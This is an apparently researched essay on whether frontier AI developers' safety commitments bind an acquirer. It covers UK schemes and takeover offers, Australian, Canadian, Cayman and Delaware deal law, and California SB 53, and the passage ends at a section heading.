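# Binding commitments in acquisitions of frontier AI developers

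## What has to be protected when an AI developer is sold?

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these companies have made public safety commitments about how they test a new model, what they do if it is dangerous, and who decides. When another company or an investor buys the developer (the "target"), control over those commitments passes to the buyer (the "acquirer"), which may not want them. How freely the acquirer can drop a commitment depends on the commitment's legal form before the sale and on anything the acquirer promised in the deal agreement, the contract that sets the terms of the purchase.

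The form of the purchase also affects what carries over. If the acquirer buys the shares, the target remains the same legal person, with the same charter, contracts and debts, and only the people who vote the shares change. If the acquirer buys assets, it gets the models, data and equipment on an agreed list, while the charter and policies stay with the seller. Some buyers mainly want the researchers, as the law firm Katten pointed out in a June 2026 article on AI deals. When researchers change employers, their old employer's safety policy does not transfer with them.

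### The commitments and their legal status

The most common commitment is a published safety framework, in which the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and describes what it will do when a model reaches one. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for later changes to the policy. Many of these companies had agreed to publish a framework at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen organisations also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The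 text of these commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes them as voluntary.

In law, a framework of this kind is a unilateral policy. It is not a contract, because nobody gave anything in return for it, and the developer does not owe it to anyone in particular. Investors may have a claim if a company lies to them about its policy, but that gives them no right to make the company follow it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens by describing itself as a "voluntary framework". The company's board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, but does not need the trust's consent.

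Anthropic has used that freedom often. It issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's version log, the trustees gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Other changes loosened it. After a 2025 amendment, one of its security standards no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, and the rewrite of February 2026 went much further. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A member of its staff, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that the company had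 always been able to revise the policy. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, though it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Anthropic made these changes without being sold, and an acquirer that controls the board would have the same power to make them.

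The same goes for single decisions. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A new owner could quickly lift such a pause.

Some of these documents now have legal force. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law covers a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, so a sale to a large group cannot remove a developer from the law's coverage and may bring a small one under it.

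The developer still writes the framework and may change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. An acquirer could therefore raise the threshold for danger, but would have to justify the change publicly. After that, it would only have to follow the weaker version. Breaking the framework carries a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so former shareholders and the general public cannot. Employees who assess catastrophic risks, however, can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and that right does not depend on who owns the company.

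New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, which *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own risk practices and giving public bodies the means to check them. The approach sets no minimum level of safety, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found no state rule setting a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. That may change, as *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November.

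A committee that can stop a release is part of the company's internal organisation, and its members answer to the company. A later board can abolish the committee by resolution if the board created it that way, but if the charter provides for it, the charter has to be amended first, which normally takes a shareholder vote. A body that appears to oversee releases may also lack the power to stop one. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and inform the board and the trustees afterwards. They need approval from the board and the trustees only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose.

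Outside testing can rest on a contract between the developer and the tester, which the tester can enforce in court, within its terms, but the public cannot. Often the developer has only announced that it will allow testing. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had made this commitment "voluntarily and unilaterally" and that he hoped to formalise such steps over time. Until that happens, management can end the access whenever it wishes. California law does require a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but as Moses notes, nothing obliges it to submit to an audit.

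A public purpose in the charter has firmer legal footing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US form of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The directors owe this duty to the corporation, and generally only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Once an acquirer holds every share, no other shareholder is left to sue. Whether a charter can guard against that depends on its terms.

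### Before completion and after it

In a sale, the parties first sign the deal agreement, and ownership passes on a later date, called completion (or "closing" in the United States). Months can pass between the two dates while shareholders vote and competition or security authorities examine the deal.

Until the sale is completed, its safety terms depend partly on whether the deal binds the target's board. Suppose the board has chosen a bidder that accepts strict safety terms, and a rival then offers 20% more money and accepts none. The directors may want to keep the first deal, but their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company, may give them reason to take the second. The shareholders may also refuse to sell at the lower price, whatever the directors think. If the first deal collapses, its safety terms are lost. Conversely, a board may learn something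 alarming about the bidder after signing and want to withdraw.

The bidder has its own concerns about the period between signing and closing. Katten observes that a target may retrain its models, alter safety guardrails or release new features during that time, and advises the parties to cover these changes in covenants and consent rights. These rights are meant to protect the value of what the bidder is buying. A bidder with a veto over changes to guardrails could block the target from tightening them just as easily as from loosening them.

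After completion, the target's old board has usually gone, and protection depends on whether the acquirer is bound by its own promises. A term that works before completion can fail afterwards, and vice versa. For example, a large break fee, which the target pays if it abandons the deal, may hold a board to a safety-minded bidder until completion, but it has no effect on what that bidder does a year later.

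### What a court can order

The usual remedy for a broken contract in England and the United States is damages, a sum of money meant to put the injured party where it would have been had the contract been performed. An injunction is an order to refrain from doing something or, less often, to do it. Specific performance is an order to carry out the promise itself, which judges have discretion over and treat as an exception. A company that disobeys either kind of order is in contempt of court. Damages are a poor remedy for broken safety promises because a former shareholder loses no money when the acquirer halves the safety research, and the people who bear the added risk never signed the contract.

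### An example sale

One invented sale will serve for the rest of the discussion. A developer has private shareholders, a published safety framework and a public purpose in its charter. An acquirer buys all the shares for cash. In the deal agreement it promises that for five years after completion:

(a) the target will release no model above a stated risk threshold without the consent of a named safety committee;

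(b) at least 10% of the target's research computing will go to safety work;

(c) the target will pursue "responsible development".

The release promise is clear about consent, which the committee either gave or did not, but its threshold is open to interpretation. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the threshold for automated research is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. In April 2026 the company had to reword the second test because readers could take it to mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, an ambiguity that an acquirer's lawyer would also have found. The agreement must also define "release" and specify whether the framework that counts is the one in force at signing or whatever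 the new board adopts later. California's statute uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to a third party. An acquirer that borrowed this definition could run a dangerous model only inside the target company and say that it had released nothing.

The computing promise specifies a percentage, which helps, but it also has to specify what the percentage is of. If the target uses 50,000 processors for research, it must give 5,000 of them to safety work. If the acquirer then merges the two companies' research departments, which together have 500,000 processors, the percentage might apply to 50,000 or 500,000 processors, or the target's research computing might no longer exist as a separate quantity. Someone also has to decide whether work that makes a model more obedient to paying customers counts as safety work. Katten advises buyers to turn technical claims into verifiable metrics with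 an agreed method of measurement. The same advice applies to sellers who want a promise like this one to hold.

A contractual promise of "responsible development" gives a judge almost no standard for measuring an acquirer's conduct, so the acquirer can call nearly any course of action responsible. The phrase echoes Anthropic's mission statement (2026), and as a statement of purpose it can still guide directors who believe in it.

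Careful drafting would fix some of these faults, but not the change in the parties' positions after the sale. The day after completion, the sellers hold cash instead of shares, and the investment funds among them may soon pass the money on to their own investors. The target may have signed the agreement too, but the acquirer now appoints the target's directors, who decide whether it sues. The acquirer may not even need to break the release promise, because if the new board can choose the committee's members, it can replace them with people who will consent.

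Sellers sometimes keep a stake in how the company does after the sale through an earnout, a part of the price that the acquirer pays later if the target meets agreed results. Katten reports that earnouts tied to technical milestones or product delivery are common in AI deals. A seller waiting for such a payment has a reason to watch the acquirer closely, but also to want the next model released early.

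### Which companies takeover rules reach

Some of the most developed rules on what boards and bidders may do in a sale apply only to public takeovers, and most frontier developers are private or American. The UK Takeover Code, for instance, applies mainly to companies with a registered office in the United Kingdom and shares that trade there. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, nine are American or belong to an American group, and the others are from South Korea, Abu Dhabi and Canada. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Google owns it, so a buyer would have to negotiate with Google.

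Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, and the next day the company announced that it had closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). A bid for Anthropic would now fall under US rules for listed companies, though Vonk reads the prospectus as leaving ordinary investors little say over control because the company has several classes of shares. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (Dina, 2026). If a developer stays private, no takeover regulator supervises the bidder's promises, so the sellers must write any protection they want into the deal agreement or the charter before they sell.

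## How far do a court-approved scheme and a takeover offer bind the target's board?

A bidder that wants to buy a whole company under UK law can do so in two main ways. In a takeover offer, it asks each shareholder to sell. In a scheme of arrangement, the target puts the sale to its shareholders and then to a court, and if both approve, the sale binds every shareholder, including those who voted against it. Davies (2016), in *The Transactional Scope of Takeover Law in Comparative Perspective*, traces the difference to whether the company itself makes a decision. A scheme requires one, while an offer works through contracts between the bidder and individual shareholders. The board therefore has much more to do in a scheme, and more opportunities to stop the process.

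The Takeover Panel, a regulator with statutory powers, applies the Takeover Code to both schemes and takeover offers. A UK company stays under the Code for two years after delisting, according to Slaughter and May's *A Guide to Takeovers in the United Kingdom* (2026), so a developer could not escape it by delisting shortly before a sale. Suppose for now that the developer in the example sale is an English company with 100 million shares on the London Stock Exchange.

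### The steps of a scheme

The bidder first approaches the target's board in private. *Lawful circumvention of the jurisdiction of the Takeover Panel in UK takeovers* (Mukwiri) explains that the proposal in practice ends there if the directors do not support it. If the directors support it, the bidder announces a firm intention to buy. The target then asks the High Court to order a meeting of shareholders and sends them a document setting out the terms, normally within 28 days of the announcement.

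At the meeting, more than half of the shareholders who vote must approve the scheme, and those in favour must hold at least 75% by value of the shares voted. The bidder cannot vote any shares it already owns.

The target then returns to court for approval. The judge checks that the company followed the statute, that those who voted fairly represented the rest, and that an honest and intelligent shareholder could reasonably have voted in favour. This test does not cover whether the acquirer will run the target's models safely. The scheme takes effect when the target delivers the court's order to the registrar of companies, and after that neither side can withdraw. Until then, the target can halt the process by not taking the next step.

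The statute also lets a shareholder or creditor apply to the court. But a hostile bidder cannot use this to bypass the directors, because the High Court held in *Re Savoy Hotel* (1981) that it cannot approve a scheme unless the company has agreed to it, through its board or a general meeting.

### The steps of an offer

A takeover offer does not need the target's agreement. The bidder must notify the board before announcing the offer, but in a hostile bid, which the board opposes, it usually does so only a few minutes before, according to Slaughter and May. After the announcement, the bidder has 28 days to send its offer document to shareholders, but it needs the board's consent to send it in the first 14. An unwilling board has little other control over the timetable.

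In a takeover offer, each shareholder decides individually whether to accept. The bidder must obtain shares carrying more than 50% of the votes, normally by "Day 60", which the Takeover Panel (2023) defines as the 60th day after publication of the offer document, unless the date moves. Most bidders set this acceptance condition at 90% and keep the right to lower it to just over 50%. Shareholders can withdraw their acceptances until the bidder meets this condition. Once all the conditions are met, the offer becomes "unconditional". The bidder must then pay for the shares and gains control of the target, and the target's board cannot reverse the change of control.

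A bidder that reaches 90% of the shares covered by the offer can force the remaining holders to sell, which is known as a squeeze-out. A court normally gets involved only at this stage, if a holder complains that the price is unfair. Mukwiri reports that judges place a heavy burden of proof on holders who complain.

### The thresholds in shares

Suppose the bidder owns no shares yet and the holders of 60 million of the company's 100 million shares vote on its scheme. The scheme needs the support of 75% of the shares voted, which is 45 million, and of a majority of the holders voting, which is at least 501 if 1,000 vote. The owners of 45% of the company can therefore sell all of it. More than 15 million votes against would be needed to defeat the scheme, and the 40 million unvoted shares have no effect.

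In a takeover offer, a shareholder who does nothing in effect refuses it. The same 45 million shares would not be enough, because the bidder needs at least 50,000,001. With 70 million, the bidder would control the developer, but the holders of the other 30 million would remain shareholders. The bidder could force them out only after reaching 90 million.

A bidder that already owns 20 million of the target's 100 million shares is better off making an offer than using a scheme. In an offer, it needs only another 30,000,001 shares for control. For a squeeze-out, it needs 90% of the other 80 million, or 72 million. In a scheme, it cannot vote its own 20 million shares.

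These differences matter to a minority that cares about safety. If employees and a charitable foundation who distrust the bidder together own 12 million shares, and 60 million shares vote on a scheme, they have 20% of the votes, which is too few to block it. They are paid in cash and no longer have a stake in the company. In a takeover offer they can refuse to sell, and even if everyone else accepts, the bidder gets only 88 million shares and cannot squeeze them out. They keep their votes and some rights to sue. If enough other shareholders also refuse, they may be able to protect the charter, because changing an English company's articles takes 75% of the votes cast.

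Davies describes how small shareholders who stay on may come under pressure to sell at a price they think too low. If a controlling shareholder proposes to take the company off the stock market, they may sell because they fear being unable to do so later.

Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, and since February 2026 the Code has applied a further test to offers for these companies. According to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*, an offer must win more than 50% of the votes both as they stand and as they will be immediately after the extra votes convert or lapse. A founder with a tenth of the shares and most of the votes can still block a sale, but cannot force one against the wishes of most of the other owners.

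Bidders usually prefer the scheme because it gives them either the whole company or nothing. Mukwiri counts 43 schemes among the 53 firm bids announced in the UK in 2021, or 81%. The usual structure is therefore the one that depends most on the board and leaves no dissenting shareholders in the company.

### What binds the bidder

Under Rule 2.7 of the Code, a bidder that announces a firm intention to make an offer must go through with it unless a stated condition allows it to stop. A change in the economy, the industry or politics does not release the bidder, though the Panel may do so if a rival announces a higher offer.

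The conditions give the bidder little room to withdraw. They may not depend on its own opinion, and it needs the Panel's consent to invoke most of them. It must show that the circumstances are of "material significance" to it in the context of the offer. If it relies on a material adverse change in the target's business, it must prove events that it could not reasonably have foreseen and that are "of an entirely exceptional nature", according to Slaughter and May's account of the Panel's rulings. A liability it missed during its own checks does not normally count. A bidder that discovers a serious flaw in the developer's newest model a week after announcing its offer may well still have to buy the company.

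### What the target may not promise

Before 2011, UK bidders routinely demanded that the target promise not to seek other offers and pay a fee if the deal failed. The Panel concluded that such terms could keep rival bidders away or lead them to offer less. In September 2011 it brought in the present Rule 21.2, which, with a few exceptions, bans any agreement or commitment between target and bidder in connection with an offer.

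The Takeover Panel's *Practice Statement No 29* (2015), which is guidance rather than part of the Code, explains how far the ban goes. A target may not promise to cooperate with the bidder, or to publish the scheme document or hold the shareholders' meeting by a certain date. It may still do all of these things voluntarily. The bidder can protect itself only by making its bid conditional on a final date, after which it may withdraw.

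The target also may not promise to run its business in a particular way before completion, so a bidder under the Code cannot obtain the consent rights over models and guardrails that Katten recommends. Without its shareholders' approval, the target must not take "frustrating action", meaning steps that would defeat the bid. A board that waits until a bid is imminent before handing its most capable model to a foundation could breach that rule.

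The ban covers most break fees payable by the target. The Panel may allow one when the target runs a formal sale process or when a second bidder competes with an existing one. The fee is then normally limited to 1% of the target's value and is payable only if another offer succeeds. If the first bid values the developer at £5 billion, that limit is £50 million, which would hardly deter a rival willing to pay £1 billion more.

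Rule 21.2 leaves the bidder free to make its own promises. It may agree to pay the target a "reverse break fee" if, for instance, a competition authority blocks the deal. It can make that fee conditional on the board continuing to recommend the offer, but not on the board refusing to talk to rival bidders. The Takeover Panel also accepts commitments by the target that take effect only once the offer has succeeded, since these do not deter rival bidders. The bidder could therefore make the three safety promises in the example sale, or give a post-offer undertaking (a promise about later conduct that the Panel can enforce), but the directors could not agree to stay with that bidder.

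### What shareholders can promise

Shareholders are freer than directors to commit themselves to a bid. Before announcing, a bidder often collects irrevocable undertakings, in which large shareholders agree to accept its offer or vote for its scheme. Some of these lapse if a higher offer appears, and others last until the bid itself lapses. If 60 million votes are cast on a scheme, the bidder needs 45 million of them, and it already has two thirds of that number if the developer's founders and early investors have committed 30 million shares.

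A director who owns shares in the target may sign an undertaking to support the bid as a shareholder, but may not promise the bidder how to act as a director. The Takeover Panel treats it as a breach of Rule 21.2 if the undertaking also obliges the director to recommend the bid, vote for it at board meetings or report approaches from rival bidders, even if those obligations are stated to be subject to the director's duties.

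The Takeover Panel's notes also allow a target's advisers to collect commitments from shareholders not to accept an offer. Anyone who plans to ask private individuals for an irrevocable commitment must consult the Panel first, so that those individuals get adequate information and a realistic chance to take independent advice. This would protect the many employees of an AI developer who hold small amounts of stock.

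### Can directors promise to recommend a bid?

Where the target is subject to the Code, Rule 21.2 prevents a scheme or an offer from binding its board. For a private English company, the answer depends on general company law, where the decisions are not entirely consistent.

In *Rackham v Peek Foods* (1977), a company agreed to buy a property business if its own shareholders approved, and its directors promised their best efforts to obtain that approval. The property market then fell, and the directors advised against the purchase. In *John Crowther v Carpets International* (1985), a company agreed to sell a subsidiary on similar terms, then received a better offer. Both courts refused to enforce the directors' promise, because shareholders are entitled to honest advice when they vote.

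In the Scottish case *Dawson International v Coats Patons*, the Coats Patons board agreed to support Dawson's takeover bid for the company, then recommended a rival's bid. In 1988 Lord Cullen declined to dismiss Dawson's claim at the outset because he did not accept that a company can never have its own interest in who buys its shares. Dawson lost at trial, where the judge found that the two companies had made no binding contract.

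The leading authority is *Fulham v Cabra*, a 1992 Court of Appeal decision that did not involve a takeover. According to Estates Gazette's *Fulham Football Club Ltd and others v Cabra Estates plc*, the club's landlord wanted to build on the club's ground. In January 1990 the landlord agreed to pay the club large sums, and in return the club's directors undertook to support the landlord's planning applications for up to seven years. By 1992 the directors had decided that the latest application was bad for the club. They asked the court to declare that they were free to say so at a public inquiry, arguing among other things that directors cannot sign away their future judgement.

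The court held the directors to their promise. It adopted the rule from an Australian case, *Thorby v Goldberg* (1964), that directors may bind themselves to do whatever is needed to carry out a contract if they honestly believe, when the company makes it, that it is in the company's interests. They have used their judgement when they sign and need not be free to use it again. The judges added that *Rackham* and *Crowther* might be right on their facts, but would be wrong if they meant that directors can never bind themselves. Under a similar principle now in the Companies Act 2006, a director does not breach the duty of independent judgement by following an agreement that the company has properly made.

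*Fulham* does not settle the matter for the sale of an AI developer, for two reasons. First, the football club itself received the money, whereas in a share sale the shareholders receive the price, so it is harder to show that the promise benefits the company. The developer's board has a better argument if the bidder also commits computing power or research funding to the developer. Second, a recommendation is advice. According to the Estates Gazette report, the court said that no undertaking can lawfully require false evidence, and a promise to recommend a bid that the directors have come to think dangerous would require something close to false advice.

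A private English company can therefore probably bind itself to call a meeting, supply information or stop looking for other buyers, provided the directors honestly thought this served the company when they signed. A promise to recommend the bid whatever happens later is much less safe to rely on.

### Australian deal agreements

Australian law also has schemes and offers, but it lets the target commit itself much further. Allens' *Schemes of arrangement (for companies)* describes the usual steps. The bidder and target sign a scheme implementation agreement, the target prepares a booklet for shareholders, the corporate regulator reviews it, and the court orders a meeting. After the vote, the target returns to court for approval. As in the UK, a scheme works only for friendly deals, because the target has to produce the booklet and make the court applications.

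An Australian target, unlike a UK one, usually promises exclusivity. It agrees not to seek rival bids or negotiate with rival bidders, and to tell the first bidder about any approaches. It often also agrees to pay a break fee. These promises have an exception, the "fiduciary out", which lets directors deal with a better proposal when their duties require it. Moriarty and Halstead (2022), in *Is a break fee the only remedy if you walk away*, say it is well established that Australia's Takeovers Panel expects a target to have this exception, both in early exclusivity arrangements and in the final agreement.

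The bidder normally has no such exception, which led to a dispute between two Australian fund managers. In August 2022 Perpetual agreed to buy Pendal through a scheme, paying in cash and Perpetual shares. In November a consortium offered to buy Perpetual itself, first at A$30 a share and then at A$33, on condition that the Pendal purchase did not go ahead. Perpetual's board rejected both offers, but Pendal had reason to fear that it would accept a third offer. The agreement with Pendal required Perpetual to pay a A$23 million break fee if it withdrew, and a separate clause set Perpetual's "maximum liability" at the same amount. Perpetual maintained that it could pay the fee and withdraw.

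Pendal asked the Supreme Court of New South Wales whether the cap ruled out an order to perform. Justice Black held that it did not, because the clause limited only payments of money. He observed that the fee might compensate Pendal but not its shareholders, who would lose the chance to sell. He said courts are more willing to order performance when a breach harms people outside the contract in this way. Even if a full order proved difficult, the court might still make a narrower one, such as requiring Perpetual to sign the deed poll, in which a bidder promises shareholders directly that it will pay them.

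The judge did not order Perpetual to do anything, because Pendal had asked only whether the remedy was still available. Bailey recounts in *Specific performance is essential* that the consortium never made a formal offer and that the purchase of Pendal went through in early 2023. The ruling shows that paying a break fee does not automatically release a party from a deal, but the decision depended on the wording of one contract. Lawyers can draft a cap that excludes other remedies, and a bidder with doubts about its own safety promises would have a reason to ask for one.

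The 2023 agreement for Develop Global to buy Essential Metals contained a clause that Bailey, a fund manager, had not seen spelt out in an Australian scheme before. In it, the two companies accepted that damages "may not be a sufficient remedy" and that specific performance and injunctions were available even if one side could end the agreement or claim a break fee. The clause applied to both companies, so the bidder could have invoked it against the target. It could not have guaranteed a sale, because even if a court ordered the companies to carry on with the scheme, shareholders could still vote no and the judge could still refuse approval. The court could also decline to grant either remedy, whatever the companies had agreed.

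### When the bidder loses in court and the deal still fails

The dispute over Mayne Pharma, an Australian drug company, also tested a target's rights. In February 2025 the American company Cosette agreed to buy it for A$7.40 a share. Cosette tried to terminate in June, citing weak sales and a critical letter from the US drug regulator. The agreement allowed this only if events were reasonably expected to reduce a measure of annual earnings by at least A$10.76 million. In October Justice Black found that Cosette had not proved such a fall and declared its termination invalid. He also held that Cosette had confirmed the deal, including in court documents, when it already knew the facts it later complained of. *NSW Supreme Court reaffirms high threshold for material adverse change in M&A*, by Mayne's lawyers Gilbert + Tobin, adds that he took account of the effect of schemes on employees and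 local communities.

Mayne won in court in October, but the sale did not go ahead because the Australian Treasurer blocked it in November on national interest grounds. According to Business News Australia's *Mayne Pharma wins $13.27m costs award against Cosette*, Mayne alleges that Cosette and its affiliates deliberately caused the refusal, which Cosette disputes. Cosette has appealed against the October ruling, and Capital Brief's *Cosette Pharmaceuticals to appeal Mayne Pharma court ruling* describes a looming dispute over a break fee of A$6.72 million, about 1% of the A$672 million price.

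Mayne has since sued for damages, partly on behalf of its shareholders. The shareholders could not rely on the deed poll because it takes effect only after they and the court have approved the scheme, as Mallesons' *Mayne Pharma* points out. The agreement was meant to fill this gap by making Mayne a trustee of its shareholders' rights against Cosette. Whether an Australian court will award the shareholders the profit they would have made on the sale is still unsettled.

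Two lessons from the case apply directly to an AI developer that wants to keep a safety-minded bidder in a deal. First, the agreement needs to last longer than the trial. In this case, it was due to expire on 20 November 2025, about five weeks after the judgment. Mallesons' *The Mayne point is you can't walk away that easily* recommends an automatic extension while a court hears a claim for performance. Second, the seller needs to pay attention to the bidder's dealings with regulators. Reichel and Cummins (2025), in *The sleeper issue in the Mayne Pharma scheme*, expect targets to require foreign bidders to agree in advance what they will tell the foreign investment authority, and to stick to it.

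### Canada and the Cayman Islands

Cohere, a developer based in Toronto, would probably change hands through a plan of arrangement, the Canadian counterpart of a scheme. The target obtains a preliminary court order, shareholders vote on the plan, usually with a two-thirds majority required, and a judge then decides whether it is fair and reasonable. Canadian agreements commonly contain exclusivity, a break fee and a fiduciary exception, much as in Australia. Canadian law also clearly allows directors to consider more than the price. In *BCE Inc v 1976 Debentureholders* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada held that directors owe their duty to the corporation and that neither shareholders' interests nor any other group's automatically come first.

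Several Chinese developers' parent companies, including Alibaba, are incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A Cayman scheme also needs the court's approval and 75% by value of the shares voted, but shareholder schemes have not needed a majority by number of shareholders since 2022. Buyers can instead use a statutory merger, which normally needs two thirds of the votes. Cayman law has no general equivalent of Rule 21.2, so how far the board can bind itself depends on the contract, directors' duties similar to England's, and the rules of the exchange where the shares trade.

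### Whether a board should be free to withdraw

The argument for leaving directors free is that they learn more after signing. A bidder may dismiss its own safety staff, or reveal during planning meetings that it intends to release a model the target has held back. An English board in the middle of a scheme can respond by withdrawing its recommendation and declining to go back to court. A board that had promised to complete the scheme might have to help transfer the developer to a bidder it no longer trusted.

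This freedom matters less if the bidder switches to an offer and asks the shareholders directly. Slaughter and May expect the prospectus rules that took effect in January 2026 to make switching much easier for bidders that pay in their own shares. The Panel takes no view on the merits of a bid, and the target's board may not frustrate one. A board's opposition still matters a good deal in practice. Mukwiri reports that one of the three hostile UK bids in 2021 succeeded while still hostile, and that all four in 2019 failed. Those targets were ordinary companies, though, and a buyer who badly wanted a leading AI laboratory might offer a price that few shareholders would refuse.

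The same freedom is a problem when the first bidder has accepted safety terms and a rival offers 20% more without them. If the bids are £50 and £60 a share, the difference for 100 million shares is £1 billion. The directors may prefer the lower bid. The Takeover Panel's *Review of Certain Aspects of the Regulation of Takeover Bids* (2011) confirmed that boards are "not limited in the factors" they may consider when giving their opinion on an offer. But they don't have to prefer the lower bid, and the rival can make its own offer to the shareholders whatever the directors advise.

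Under the Code, a developer that wants to keep a safety-minded bidder must rely on its shareholders. If 60 million shares are voted, holders of just over 15 million must vote against a rival's scheme to defeat it. A rival's offer is harder to stop, because holders of 50 million shares must refuse it. Founders and early investors who own half the company could give irrevocable undertakings that remain binding if a higher bid arrives. They would be giving up their share of the £1 billion to keep the safety terms, and the board cannot force them to do so.

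In Australia, or in a private sale outside the Code, the agreement can partly bind the target's board. It can bar the board from seeking rival bids but let it withdraw if specified safety facts emerge, such as a false statement about the bidder's own testing. It can also define a rival proposal as "superior" only if it includes equivalent safety terms. That would make it harder for directors to drop the first bidder for money alone, but a definition so narrow that it kept them from following their duties would be open to challenge before the Australian Takeovers Panel or in court.

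## What changes when the target is a Delaware company?

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in California, but both are Delaware public benefit corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. A Delaware board can promise a bidder much more than the UK Takeover Code allows. It may agree not to look for other buyers, accept limits on how it runs the business before completion, and commit the company to pay a break fee. Unlike a scheme of arrangement, which requires court hearings, a Delaware merger ordinarily needs no judge's approval. Courts get involved only if someone sues, usually in the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company cases without a jury.

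Suppose the developer in the example sale is a Delaware company with 100 million shares. The bidder that accepts the three safety promises offers $50 a share, or $5 billion. A rival offers $60 a share and promises nothing.

### A merger with a shareholder vote

Most friendly purchases of a whole Delaware company are mergers. The bidder typically sets up an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target and disappears. The target survives with the bidder as its only shareholder, and everyone else's shares become a right to payment.

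Section 251 of the Delaware Code's *Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* sets out the steps for a merger. The target's board approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. Shareholders then get at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, where the holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must vote in favour. The merger takes effect when the company files the agreement, or a shorter certificate, with the state.

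Because the majority is of outstanding shares, not voting has the same effect as voting no. The bidder in the example needs 50,000,001 votes regardless of turnout. If the holders of 60 million shares vote, that is 83% of the votes cast, compared with the 75% required in an English scheme. But once the bidder has its majority, the merger binds all shareholders. Those who object to a cash price can ask the court to appraise their shares, which may get them more money but does not let them keep their stake.

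The merger agreement is a contract, so it commits the board once signed, within limits that the courts impose. The statute lets the agreement give either board a right to terminate at any time before the merger takes effect, even after shareholders have approved it. It also lets the terms depend on outside facts, including a determination by "any person or body". A developer could combine these rules in a clause that lets its board withdraw if a named evaluator finds that the bidder misreported its own safety tests. Without such a clause, a board that learns something alarming after the vote will usually have to complete the sale.

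Private companies can approve a merger much faster than public ones. Unless the charter says otherwise, a Delaware company's shareholders can approve a merger by signing written consents instead of holding a meeting. If a few founders and funds own most of a developer, they can sign within hours of the board's signature, leaving the directors almost no time to reconsider.

After the merger, the surviving company takes on the debts and duties of both companies, so a contract with an outside tester stays in force. But the merger agreement can rewrite the entire charter and remove the company's public benefit status.

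### A tender offer followed by a merger

The parties can avoid the vote by using section 251(h). The bidder makes a takeover offer, called a tender offer in the US, for all the voting shares. If it then holds as many shares as a vote would have required, normally a majority, the merger follows "as soon as practicable". Shareholders who did not sell receive the same price. US securities rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so a deal that needs no lengthy regulatory review can finish in about six weeks.

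A company can be bought this way only if, just before signing, its shares are listed on a national exchange or it has more than 2,000 registered holders. Anthropic has met this test since its November listing. A private developer with few registered holders would need a vote or written consents. A company's charter can also expressly require a vote.

The target's board can act on any right to withdraw until the bidder irrevocably accepts the shares. After that, the merger is close to automatic. In the English example, holders of 12 million shares could refuse an offer and remain in the company, but in Delaware the bidder can force out such holders once it has just over half the shares.

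The rival can make a tender offer without the board's agreement, but it could not use section 251(h), which requires a merger agreement with the target. The board can also adopt a "poison pill", which would count as frustrating action under the UK rules. The pill lets every shareholder except the hostile bidder buy new shares cheaply once that bidder's holding passes a set level. This dilution is so expensive for a hostile bidder that it normally has to win over the directors or persuade shareholders to replace them. A Delaware board can therefore do more than an English one to protect a safety-minded bidder, provided it can justify its actions in court.

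### The duty to seek the best price

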